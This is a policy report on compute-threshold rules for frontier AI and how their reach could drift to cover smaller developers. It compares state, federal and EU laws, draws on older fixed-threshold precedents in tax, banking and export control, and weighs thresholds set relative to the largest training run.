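# Safeguards for keeping AI compute rules confined to frontier development

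## What compute-triggered rules are and how their reach can grow

A compute-triggered rule is a legal duty that applies only to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called the compute threshold. The usual threshold in American law is 10^26 operations. Legislators chose figures of this size to reach only the few companies that build frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems of their time. Both supporters and critics of these laws worry that the rules will come to bind small firms, university researchers or ordinary computer users as well. Several legal devices might prevent this, and which one suits a given rule depends on how the rule's reach could grow.

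### Training compute as a filter

Developers train a model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numeric values that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps in that process, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares this total to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. Running at that speed for a week, it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Ten thousand such chips would need about a year to reach 10^26 FLOP.

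The case for using training compute as a legal trigger starts from scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction errors fall as compute rises. Models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage when someone misuses them or when they fail. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing how the model works. User counts and safety test scores come too late to give an early warning, because nobody knows how many users a model will have before its release or how it will score before it exists.

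Cost also keeps small developers out of reach of compute-triggered rules. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) estimates that 10^26 FLOP of cloud compute costs at least $100 million, more than any consumer, university lab or start-up could afford. That minimum looks low, because the paper's own inputs (an H100 chip performing 990 trillion operations a second, 30% utilization, $5.60 an hour) give roughly $520 million. The same calculation gives about $100 million for 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the paper's figure for GPT-4. Small developers could not afford either amount in early 2024, but this protection depends on compute prices, which change.

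Compute is also only a proxy for what legislators care about. Better algorithms get more from the same amount of compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that estimates the gain for language models is equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP would take about 6 × 10^24. Specialized models need far less compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes at a superhuman level, took fewer than 10^23 FLOP. Changes after training can matter too. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single graphics processor.

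A compute threshold will make two kinds of mistake. Overinclusion means covering models that lack the risk the rule targets, such as a very large model that turns out to be harmless. Underinclusion means missing models that have it. In a 2024 critique, Hooker questioned whether compute tracks risk closely and warned that thresholds may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she misjudges what a threshold is for, though they concede that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They would therefore use it to decide who must notify a regulator and test their models, and would generally use the test results to decide which precautions to require. This approach is sensible, and it makes overinclusion less serious, because a wrongly included firm can live with a reporting duty much more easily than with a ban.

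### The main rules

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first compute threshold in October 2023, but President Trump revoked the order on taking office. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, set a threshold ten times lower. EU legislators amended the act in July 2026 (summarized in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), but the duties for general-purpose models continue to apply as planned, according to the National Law Review. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reported that the industry group CCIA had wanted the EU's "outdated" threshold raised.

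American states acted next. California's definition of a frontier model (AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025, a database copy of the enacted text) recurs almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a comparison of the three by the law firm Latham & Watkins, finds their threshold definitions "materially identical".

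A bipartisan group in Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill would bar states from imposing their own new duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting. LegiScan's page *FRONTIER Act* (2026) tracks the bill's progress through the House.

| Rule | Threshold | Who is covered | Core duties | Status, December 2026 | Source |
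|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained on biological sequence data | Companies developing models above the line | Notify the government of training; report on security of model weights; share safety-test results | No longer in force; President Trump revoked it | Heim and Koessler; Sastry and colleagues |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP, which creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | Providers of general-purpose models above the line | Notify the European Commission; evaluate models; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; maintain cybersecurity | In force; duties for these models kept their timetable in the 2026 amendments | Heim and Koessler; National Law Review |
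| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | All developers above the line, with heavier duties for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | All: transparency reports; incident reports within 15 days. Large: a published safety framework; summaries of risks from internal use | In force since 1 January 2026 | AGORA; Latham & Watkins |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 operations | Same two tiers, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement every two years | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate; Latham & Watkins |
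| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Same two tiers | As in New York, with yearly disclosure, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Illinois General Assembly; Latham & Watkins |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 10^26 operations | Three tiers, set by revenue and AI spending | All: transparency and incident reports. Large: published framework and yearly audit. Very large: ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier | Bill; went to two House committees on 23 July 2026, with no later action listed by early September | Rep. Trahan's office; LegiScan |

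### What "confined" can mean

A promise to keep these rules confined could refer to the number of developers covered, the number of models covered, or the danger those models pose. The California legislature was partly concerned with developers, since its findings mention "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Rep. Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's sponsor, told Ripon Advance (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*) that the bill focuses on "the largest developers and most advanced models", which combines two of these meanings.

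The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires the official who adjusts its thresholds to aim to cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and no others. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as one where the model helps with a biological weapon.

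For now, a rule meant to cover few developers and a rule meant to cover dangerous models would probably apply to much the same companies, but that could change quickly. Suppose that by 2030 a thousand firms can afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP. A legislator who wanted to cover few developers would raise the threshold, but one who wanted to cover dangerous models would first have to ask whether a 10^26 model had become harmless. Algorithmic progress suggests the opposite, since the same compute now yields a more capable model. Heim and Koessler list such efficiency gains as a reason to lower the threshold. As reasons to raise it, they list evidence that covered models pose little risk and the arrival of poorly resourced developers for whom compliance is a heavy burden. Society's defenses also matter, because hospitals and banks may become better prepared within a few years for a model that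 could once have caused havoc.

The California legislature's findings also state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Such legislation would widen the law's reach, but legislators would vote on it openly. Scope drift occurs when a rule's reach grows without anyone making a new decision to expand it, and most of the proposed safeguards are aimed at this kind of growth.

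### Three routes of growth

The easiest way for a rule to drift beyond frontier developers is for its threshold to stay fixed while training compute grows. Training compute for leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, according to *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024), and Heim and Koessler put the recent pace at about fourfold a year. In 2023, a threshold of 10^26 was five times GPT-4's estimated training compute. At fourfold annual growth, the largest training runs would reach that threshold in about fourteen months. Smaller developers follow as chips get cheaper, and the law then covers them without any official acting. Fixed dollar thresholds have the same weakness, since inflation slowly lowers the real value of the $500 million revenue line in the state laws.

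The matching safeguards either change the threshold automatically or require someone to review it. A frontier-relative threshold, set as a fraction of the largest training run to date, rises with the frontier. Indexing similarly adjusts monetary amounts in law by tying them to a published measure such as inflation. Scheduled reviews are weaker. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature each year whether to update the definitions, but the old threshold stands until legislators act.

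A rule's reach can also grow while the threshold stays at 10^26, if more computation counts toward it. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main run on broad data, partly because in the large models they knew of, later fine-tuning usually added about 1% and at most about 14%. The EU's recitals and the American laws count later stages too. On those 2024 figures, the choice hardly changes who is covered, but it would matter a great deal if developers came to use as much compute on later stages as on pre-training. A definition can also widen by adding a second, lower threshold. Executive Order 14110 had one for models trained on biological sequence data, a thousand times below its main threshold, because a model too small to reach the main one might still help someone design a pathogen.

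Clear counting rules, and limits on who may change them, directly address this kind of widening. Exemptions protect particular groups regardless of how much compute is counted. New York's act, for example, does not apply to accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. Size tiers similarly spare smaller companies the heavier duties. Rules that add affiliates' revenue together limit this relief so that a large company can't split itself up to qualify, but careless drafting could also cover firms with only loose corporate ties.

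The reach of these rules can also grow in a third way, without changes to the threshold or the counting rules, when officials collect information or acquire a power for one purpose and later use it for another. New York's AI office may, at its discretion, share incident reports and summaries of companies' internal risk assessments with other government bodies. It may also consider new reporting requirements that further the act's safety and transparency aims. Illinois also lets officials share incident reports, though they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security. These provisions don't bring small developers under the law today, but they allow the government to expand its use of what it learns from covered companies even if the number of those companies stays the same.

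The safeguards here are purpose limits, which restrict data or powers to stated ends, and data minimization, which keeps officials from collecting more data than those ends require. Outside reviewers can check that officials follow both. Emergency powers need similar limits, and the FRONTIER Act has some. Under the Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding, and the developer could go to court.

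Sunset clauses and retrospective evaluations apply to all three routes. A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it, and a retrospective evaluation examines what a rule has done since it took effect. Either can catch drift in a rule's scope that a narrower safeguard missed, if the people responsible for the renewal or evaluation take the job seriously.

### An early list of guardrails

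Sastry and colleagues proposed five such safeguards in February 2024, before any of the three states had passed its law. The first, which mainly guards against widening definitions, is to exclude consumer-scale computing and chips not meant for AI. They estimated that AI chips for data centers made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022 and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so a rule limited to them would leave nearly all computing unaffected.

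To protect privacy, they would have cloud companies verify the identity only of customers who directly buy very large amounts of AI computing, using data the companies already hold, such as chip-hours. Future tools might let a regulator check whether a computation complied with the rules without revealing anything else. They would also reserve compute controls for harms too large for anyone to compensate for, and leave other harms to fines, taxes and other remedies after the fact. Limiting the purpose of compute rules in this way would stop legislators from using them whenever AI caused a lesser harm.

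To keep the numbers up to date, they asked for a review at least every year, covering controls that had become too loose as well as those that had become too strict. The FRONTIER Act would allow two years between threshold reviews. They wanted limits, written into the statute where possible, on the types of control, the information regulators may request and the entities regulators may regulate. They also wanted public comment on new rules, whistleblower protection, internal inspectors, advisory boards, public reports and access to the courts.

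The list is a set of design principles, and Sastry and colleagues offered little evidence on how such provisions hold up over time. Its weakest point is the line between AI computing and everything else, a problem they acknowledged. They wrote that nothing rules out training a model on many linked gaming processors, and that a determined developer might accept the loss of efficiency. They also recognized that as hardware and algorithms improve, more capabilities, including risky ones, will become possible on computers that the rules deliberately exclude. They accepted this drawback and proposed using the largest systems, which would still be governable, to develop defenses before the same capabilities spread to everyone else.

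## Fixed legal thresholds that came to cover ordinary people

Compute thresholds have existed in law only since 2023, too short a time to show what happens when nobody updates them. There is a longer record for older American rules in tax, banking and export control, where Congress or a federal agency set a figure that was high at the time and left it unchanged while incomes, prices or chip speeds rose. Four of these rules came to cover people their drafters had not had in mind. The reasons nobody prevented this vary, and only some would apply to a threshold measured in FLOP.

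### Two taxes meant for high earners

In January 1969 Treasury Secretary Joseph Barr told Congress that 155 people with incomes above $200,000 had paid no federal income tax for 1967. Members of Congress got more letters that year about those 155 people than about the Vietnam War, according to the think tank Brookings (2002). Congress passed a minimum tax later that year. Its successor is the alternative minimum tax (AMT). Taxpayers who might owe the AMT calculate their tax a second time, using different rules for income and deductions, and pay whichever amount is higher.

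Congress indexed the regular income tax for inflation but not the alternative minimum tax (AMT). In 1990 the AMT affected only about 132,000 taxpayers, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *The Alternative Minimum Tax for Individuals* (2001). By 2001 the number was about 1.8 million, and the Congressional Research Service (2006) expected it to pass 41 million by 2013 if recent tax cuts became permanent. Both inflation and the tax cuts caused the growth. People owe the AMT whenever it exceeds their regular tax, so cutting the regular tax makes more people owe the AMT even if their incomes stay the same. A rule can therefore come to cover more people because legislators changed a related law.

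Congress delayed this with temporary "patches", including one for 2010 and 2011. When that patch expired, roughly 34 million taxpayers stood to owe the AMT for 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2012). Early in 2013, Congress permanently indexed the tax, starting with the 2012 tax year, so most of those 34 million never had to pay it.

The cost of a fix helps explain why it took so long. Official forecasters measure a bill against the law as written, so their baseline included revenue from tens of millions of people whom Congress had repeatedly voted to protect. On that basis, a two-year patch proposed in 2012 would have cost $132.2 billion. Permanent indexing cost $1.816 trillion over ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Alternative Minimum Tax for Individuals*. Few legislators seem to have wanted a mass tax, but each year of delay raised the official cost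 of preventing one.

Congress has never indexed the thresholds above which retirees pay income tax on their Social Security benefits. An advisory council had proposed making half of everyone's benefits taxable, and many legislators objected. The Social Security Administration's *Research Notes & Special Studies by the Historian's Office* recounts that supporters then made the idea more palatable by adding thresholds so that people with low and moderate incomes would pay no tax on their benefits. The 1983 law set the thresholds at $25,000 for a single person and $32,000 for a couple, counting half of their benefits as income.

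At the time, *Congressional Quarterly* described the change as taxing "high-income recipients", according to an article on the website Disabled World. The Senior Citizens League, a campaign group, told Disabled World that only 8% of retirees paid the tax in 1984. By 2014 it affected 49% of beneficiaries, or 25.5 million people, according to a Congressional Budget Office projection cited by the Congressional Research Service (2016). The two figures may count slightly different groups, but that is unlikely to explain a sixfold rise. Benefits rise each year with the cost of living, as Barchart's *What Is the 1984 Tax Trap That Retiree Investors Now Face* points out, and these increases push retirees toward the tax. In 2006 the Los Angeles Times' *Hazard for Boomers* calculated that if Congress had adjusted the thresholds as it had the standard deduction, retirees would have owed nothing until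 their income passed $50,000.

Congress probably accepted this drift. When it revisited the tax in 1993, after ten years of inflation, it made up to 85% of benefits taxable for people above a second, higher pair of thresholds, and left both pairs fixed. The tax raised $51.8 billion in 2016, all of it for the Social Security trust funds and Medicare's hospital fund, so raising the thresholds would mean finding other money for pensions and hospital care. The thresholds helped win over reluctant legislators in 1983 by exempting most retirees, but that protection eroded without another vote.

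### The $10,000 cash report

American banks, casinos and money transfer firms must report any customer's cash transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day to FinCEN, the Treasury Department's financial crimes unit. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 called for reports that would be "highly useful" to investigators but set no dollar threshold. The Treasury chose $10,000 by regulation in 1972, and the GAO, Congress's audit office, found no record of why (*Currency Transaction Reports*, 2024). The figure may have come from a 1945 regulation that used the same number. Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that $10,000 would have bought two Corvettes in 1972.

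If the Treasury had adjusted the limit for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023. Financial institutions filed 12.9 million reports in fiscal year 2002 and 20.9 million in 2023. GAO calculated that an adjusted limit would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014, so roughly 19 million of the 2023 reports were for sums below the 1972 limit in real terms. Many of them record everyday commerce. Among reports that gave an industry, the most common industries were grocery and convenience stores, restaurants and bars, and gas stations.

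Inflation was only one reason for the growth since 2002. The software vendors GAO interviewed said their systems are better than human tellers at spotting several deposits that together exceed the limit. This does not affect the 90% estimate, because GAO calculated it from the size of the transactions institutions reported.

Exemptions did little to offset this growth in coverage. Banks may exempt companies listed on the major stock exchanges, but only about 6,000 companies are listed, while the 2023 reports named nearly 11 million businesses. Other regular business customers can also qualify, but large and regional banks told GAO that they seldom grant exemptions because exempting a customer takes more time and carries more legal risk than filing the reports.

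In 2023, law enforcement agencies opened less than 3% of the reports filed over the previous ten years, but they still want to keep the threshold where it is. GAO surveyed the agencies with direct access to the reports and estimated that 76% thought a higher threshold would hurt their ability to fight crime, while 52% thought a lower one would help. Homeland Security investigators said a higher threshold would make it harder to prove that a suspect knew about it, which matters because splitting a deposit to avoid a report is a crime.

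Unread reports may still have some value, since investigators search the whole database for a suspect's name and learn something even when they find nothing. IRS figures suggest that the data helps mostly through these searches. About 88% of the criminal investigations the agency opened in fiscal 2025 had a Bank Secrecy Act filing (a cash report, a suspicious activity report or a similar form) linked to the main suspect, but only about 12% started from one. This is a reasonable case for keeping some reports, but it doesn't explain why the reporting threshold should be worth about one-seventh of what it was in 1972.

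Officials have had several chances to change the reporting threshold. In 2004 an advisory group considered raising it to $20,000, which would have cut the number of reports filed in 2023 by 65%. In 2020 Congress ordered the Treasury to study whether to raise or index the threshold and to report back by January 2022. The Treasury had not done so by July 2024, and FinCEN officials cited competing priorities.

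Pressure to raise the thresholds has grown since then. A House committee sent U.S. Congress' *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2025) to the full House, and the ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) describes a Senate bill that would set the limit at $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. Roland's *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (2026) reports that members of both parties pressed FinCEN's director on the subject in July 2026. FinCEN had left an increase out of a related rule proposal. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that higher limits were under consideration.

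Meanwhile, FinCEN has lowered the limit for some people by simple order. In March 2025 it told certain money services businesses near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200, and it raised that figure to $1,000 in September, according to Orrick's *FinCEN updates its money reporting requirement min. from $200 to $1K* (2025). Blankenship's *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (2026) reports that a year later FinCEN was still applying the $1,000 figure to certain businesses in Texas and New Mexico. But in November 2026 FinCEN and the Federal Reserve dropped a plan to lower a separate $3,000 recordkeeping limit to $250 for some cross-border transfers, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026).

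### A desktop computer that counted as a supercomputer

The closest precedent for a compute threshold comes from export control. In the 1990s American officials rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. In 1996 the executive branch dropped the license requirement for most sales to civilian buyers and left exporters to work out whether a customer was military. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* records that in 1997 several computers were sent without a license to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China.

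Congress responded in November 1997 by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before they sold any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a country of concern, a group that included China, Russia, India, Israel and Pakistan. To raise that threshold, the President had to send Congress a report on the new level and then wait 180 days before the change could take effect.

President Clinton announced higher export limits on 1 July 1999. Most of the changes applied at once, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*. But the President's report went to Congress on 26 July, so the notice level could not rise from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS until late January 2000 (Federal Register, 1999).

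Apple's Power Mac G4 desktop went on sale at the end of August, during the waiting period. Even the entry-level model counted as a supercomputer under the government's definition. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* reports that the United States blocked its sale in 50 countries, though the 1997 law required only advance notice for sales to civilian buyers. Apple used the restriction in an advertisement that called rival Pentium PCs "harmless". Officials had by then concluded that machines of up to 6,500 MTOPS were too widely available to control, so the G4 remained a supercomputer in law mainly because of the waiting period.

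The 6,500 level was soon out of date too. By October 2000 the figure was 12,500, and the Federal Register (2000) announced a further rise to 28,000, which took effect on 26 February 2001, 180 days after that report went to Congress. The notice level rose fourteenfold in about thirteen months. If computer speeds double every eighteen months, a fixed limit falls by about a fifth relative to current machines during each 180-day wait. That loss is modest for a limit set well above the speed of machines on the market, but the notice level had started at desktop speeds.

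Congress intended this delay. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in October 1999, a senior member stressed "the fundamental importance of maintaining government visibility" into where American computers were going. The trade group CCIA wanted the wait abolished or drastically shortened. It called the system "badly broken" and said that controls on widely available technology did nothing for national security (CCIA, 2000). Exporters backed a bill to shorten the wait, but the bill had also raised serious concerns, according to a U.S. Senate hearing. The waiting period in the current U.S. Code is 60 days.

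CCIA had a commercial interest, but the administration agreed with its main point. A control on machines that foreign buyers can easily get elsewhere burdens ordinary sellers and does little to stop a weapons laboratory. The rule therefore became less effective as it came to cover such machines.

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is much further from covering desktops, because it counts the computation in a whole training run rather than one machine's speed. A single A100 chip would need roughly ten thousand years to reach it. The threshold would cover smaller AI companies long before home users, but that could happen quickly. Inflation took 51 years to cut the value of the $10,000 cash limit by a factor of seven. Training compute for leading systems has recently grown fourfold a year, and at that pace it grows by a factor of seven in around 17 months.

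### Why some figures move and others stay fixed

Congress can write thresholds that adjust with the economy, as it did for merger reporting. Companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department before completing it, and the law requires the commission to revise the size thresholds every year in line with gross national product. One threshold has risen from $50 million to $126.4 million in 2025 and $133.9 million in 2026, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Revises Hart-Scott-Rodino Thresholds for 2026* (2026). Had it stayed at $50 million, companies could now have to report deals little more than a third the size of the smallest ones the rule currently covers.

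The Hart-Scott-Rodino reporting threshold is indexed to gross national product, which reflects real growth as well as inflation. A deal therefore has to be about as large relative to the economy to require reporting as it did at the start. Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026) notes that the figures tend to rise every year except in a recession. Nobody has to amend the law or persuade a committee to make these adjustments.

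The four fixed thresholds seem at first to have widened their reach by accident. Legislators did not intend a tax inspired by 155 people to cover tens of millions of families, and FinCEN can't say why its limit was originally $10,000. When no reason is given for a figure, it is hard to show that the figure has become wrong, so it stays unchanged. Over time, though, the government came to depend on the wider reach for revenue from the two taxes and for information from the cash reporting and computer export rules, and people began to defend it.

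Compute thresholds bring in no tax revenue, so raising one would not create the budget loss that made the AMT so expensive to fix. A desire for information could still discourage the government from raising them, as a comparison with civil fines shows. Congress requires federal agencies to adjust their civil fines for inflation every year, and GAO (2025) found that all 49 agencies subject to the requirement had done so in 2024. Inflation weakens a fine fixed in dollars, so an agency that doesn't adjust its fines loses some of its power over offenders. But inflation makes a reporting rule with a fixed dollar limit cover more activity, so an agency that leaves the limit unchanged receives more data.

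Merger thresholds appear to be an exception, since they are indexed every year, which reduces the number of filings agencies receive. One likely reason is that the government has to do much of the work merger filings create. Officials must examine each proposed deal by a deadline, so thousands of small deals would overwhelm them. With cash reports, most of the work falls on banks. FinCEN's estimates imply that each report costs the filer about $3.40 on average. Three of the bank and credit union representatives GAO interviewed found FinCEN's estimates reasonable, but others put the cost at between $10 and $81. FinCEN bears little of this cost, since it adds each report to a database that investigators can search when needed.

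Whether an AI regulator has reason to seek a higher threshold could depend on what the law requires it to do with the reports it receives. An office that had to assess every covered developer's safety framework would have more work as soon as a fixed threshold began to cover smaller companies, which would give it a reason to ask for a higher one. If the office only stored the frameworks and incident reports, it would have little reason of its own to ask.

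## Thresholds set relative to the largest training run

A frontier-relative threshold moves whenever someone breaks the record for training compute. The rule covers a model if

C ≥ a × Cmax(t)

where C is the model's training compute, Cmax(t) is the compute of the largest training run up to date t, and a is a fraction chosen by the legislature, such as 1/10. If the largest run so far took 5 × 10^26 FLOP and a is 1/10, the threshold is 5 × 10^25. When a developer trains a model with ten times as much compute, the threshold rises tenfold too, and nobody has to amend the law. California, New York and Illinois all chose a fixed figure instead, so the case for the device rests mostly on forecasts.

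### How quickly a fixed threshold falls behind

Suppose a legislature sets a fixed threshold equal to the compute of the largest training run, and the largest run then grows g-fold a year. After t years, the largest run is g^t times the threshold, so it reaches ten times the threshold after 1/log10(g) years. With growth of 4.5-fold a year, that takes about 18 months.

The latest estimate of growth, from the research institute Epoch AI, is slightly higher. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, shows training compute for frontier language models growing about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the fixed threshold falls behind by a factor of ten in 17 months. Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth is four- to sixfold a year, which gives a range of 15 to 20 months, so the exact rate matters little, but a slowdown would matter more. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the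 growth since 2018 to longer training runs, and says growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer and developers don't make up for it with more chips.

The largest publicly known training run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. The American threshold of 10^26 is a fifth of that, and the EU's 10^25 is a fiftieth. A one-tenth rule based on the public record would therefore set the threshold at about 5 × 10^25, which is lower than in the state laws and would cover more models. It would protect smaller developers better than a fixed 10^26 only once the largest run passed 10^27.

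### Forecasts of how many models each threshold would cover

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of fixed and relative thresholds. It uses Epoch AI's database of notable models, which are highly cited, expensive to train, widely used, state of the art or historically important. It fits its forecast to 296 models from 2017 to 2023 and leaves out 2024 because the database is some months out of date.

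The forecast first projects the total compute available for AI, which it expects to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of the 6.3-fold growth in its historical data and a separate forecast of 3.4-fold growth, which gets three times the weight. It then assumes that developers will spend 40% of the total on training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% on models for release in the two years after that. Finally, it divides this training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within one order of magnitude of the year's largest, and the forecast assumes that compute will stay about that concentrated. It also assumes that the largest run will take between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute. The medians and 90% intervals come from running the simulation 1,000 times.

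| Threshold | What the row counts | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | All models so far | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | All models so far | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 (45–148) |
| One-tenth of the largest run | New models that year | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 (7–35) |

The headline comparison of 81 or 165 models with a steady 14 to 16 overstates the difference because the larger figures are running totals and the smaller ones are yearly additions. Adding up the yearly figures for the relative threshold gives about 60 models over the four years, compared with 81 above 10^26. The trends differ more than the totals. The median number of new models above 10^26 rises from 7 in 2025 to roughly 34 in 2028, while the number above the relative threshold hardly changes. In 2025, the relative threshold covers about twice as many models as 10^26 does.

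A legislature could cover fewer or more models by choosing a different fraction. A threshold at about a third of the largest run's compute (half an order of magnitude below it) would cover a median of 6 to 8 models a year, while one at about 3% (1.5 orders of magnitude below) would cover a median of 20 to 24.

Kumar and Manning checked their method by applying it to 2020 through 2023, and every observed count fell inside their 90% intervals. They overstate this result when they call it considerable evidence for the forecast, because they had drawn the method's main settings from the same years and the intervals are wide. For models within one order of magnitude of the frontier in 2023, the interval ran from 5 to 35 and the true count was 11. The observed counts for the four years were 7, 19, 16 and 11, so even a relative threshold would have given a regulator an uneven workload.

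The steady count also depends on the largest training run continuing to grow. The largest 2024 model in the data, GPT-4o, used less compute than Google's Gemini Ultra had in 2023. For 2024, the same method gives a median of 31 models within one order of magnitude of the largest, about double the later figure. When no one exceeds the previous largest run, other developers catch up and a relative threshold covers more of their models.

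Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached similar numbers with a different method. It projected the largest training run from investment, chip performance per dollar and training time, then assumed that other models would be spread out below it as they had been since 2010. The forecast was about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24, and over 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 figure was 61 in the conservative scenario and 528 in the aggressive one.

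Epoch AI's check was better because it forecast 2024 using only earlier data. The forecast was off by 5 models on average with data up to 2022, and by 8.5 with data up to 2019. The projection for 2030 is 11 models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, with 3 and 56 in the other scenarios. The number of models covered by a relative threshold may be steadier than the number covered by a fixed one, but regulators can't be sure it will stay near 15.

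Actual counts are harder to find. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. A dozen developers, including Aramco, Mistral and Inflection as well as the best-known laboratories, made the 33 models. Only Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 had estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP.

None of these figures is the number of companies regulated. Kumar and Manning note that the EU would not regulate a model offered only in China, and that companies that modify someone else's model might be regulated without appearing in their forecast. Someone worried about small developers would want a forecast of how many firms cross the threshold. Epoch AI names such a forecast as a priority for future work.

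### Other ways to make the threshold move

Legislators have tried to get some of the same protection without tying the threshold to the largest run. The final version of California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered a model only if training both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. For a fine-tuned version of a covered model, the figures were 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that the cost requirement changed nothing in the short term, since any run of that size already cost more than $100 million. It would have mattered later, as computing got cheaper.

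A 10^26 FLOP training run cost about $520 million in early 2024, according to the earlier calculation from Sastry and colleagues' inputs. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. If cloud compute per dollar grew at the same rate, the cost of such a run would drop below $100 million around early 2028. From then on, the $100 million floor would exempt models that the compute threshold alone would cover.

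A cost floor moves much more slowly than the frontier. The compute that $100 million buys grows 49% a year, so it takes almost six years to grow tenfold. More and more models would pass such a floor, but only firms able to spend $100 million on a single training run would develop them. A cost floor may therefore be the better choice for a legislator who mainly wants to spare start-ups and universities. Developers can also work out their own costs without knowing anything about their competitors.

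Another option is to cover a set number of models, such as the largest 10 or 20. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) argue that compute thresholds work best when regulators use them to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The right number depends on how many models regulators have the staff to assess. The study's forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 by dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, so a regulator using a fixed threshold can predict little about its future workload. But if the rules cover a set number of models, a company can't tell whether it is in the top 10 without knowing what everyone else has trained, and a laboratory that releases several very large models could push a competitor off the list.

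The EU AI Act applies stricter duties to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard rises as the best models improve. But the act also presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets the standard, and that figure stays fixed until the Commission changes it. A model trained with a fiftieth of the compute of the largest known run may no longer be among the most advanced, but the presumption still applies to it. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the figure to 10^26 because the current one covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

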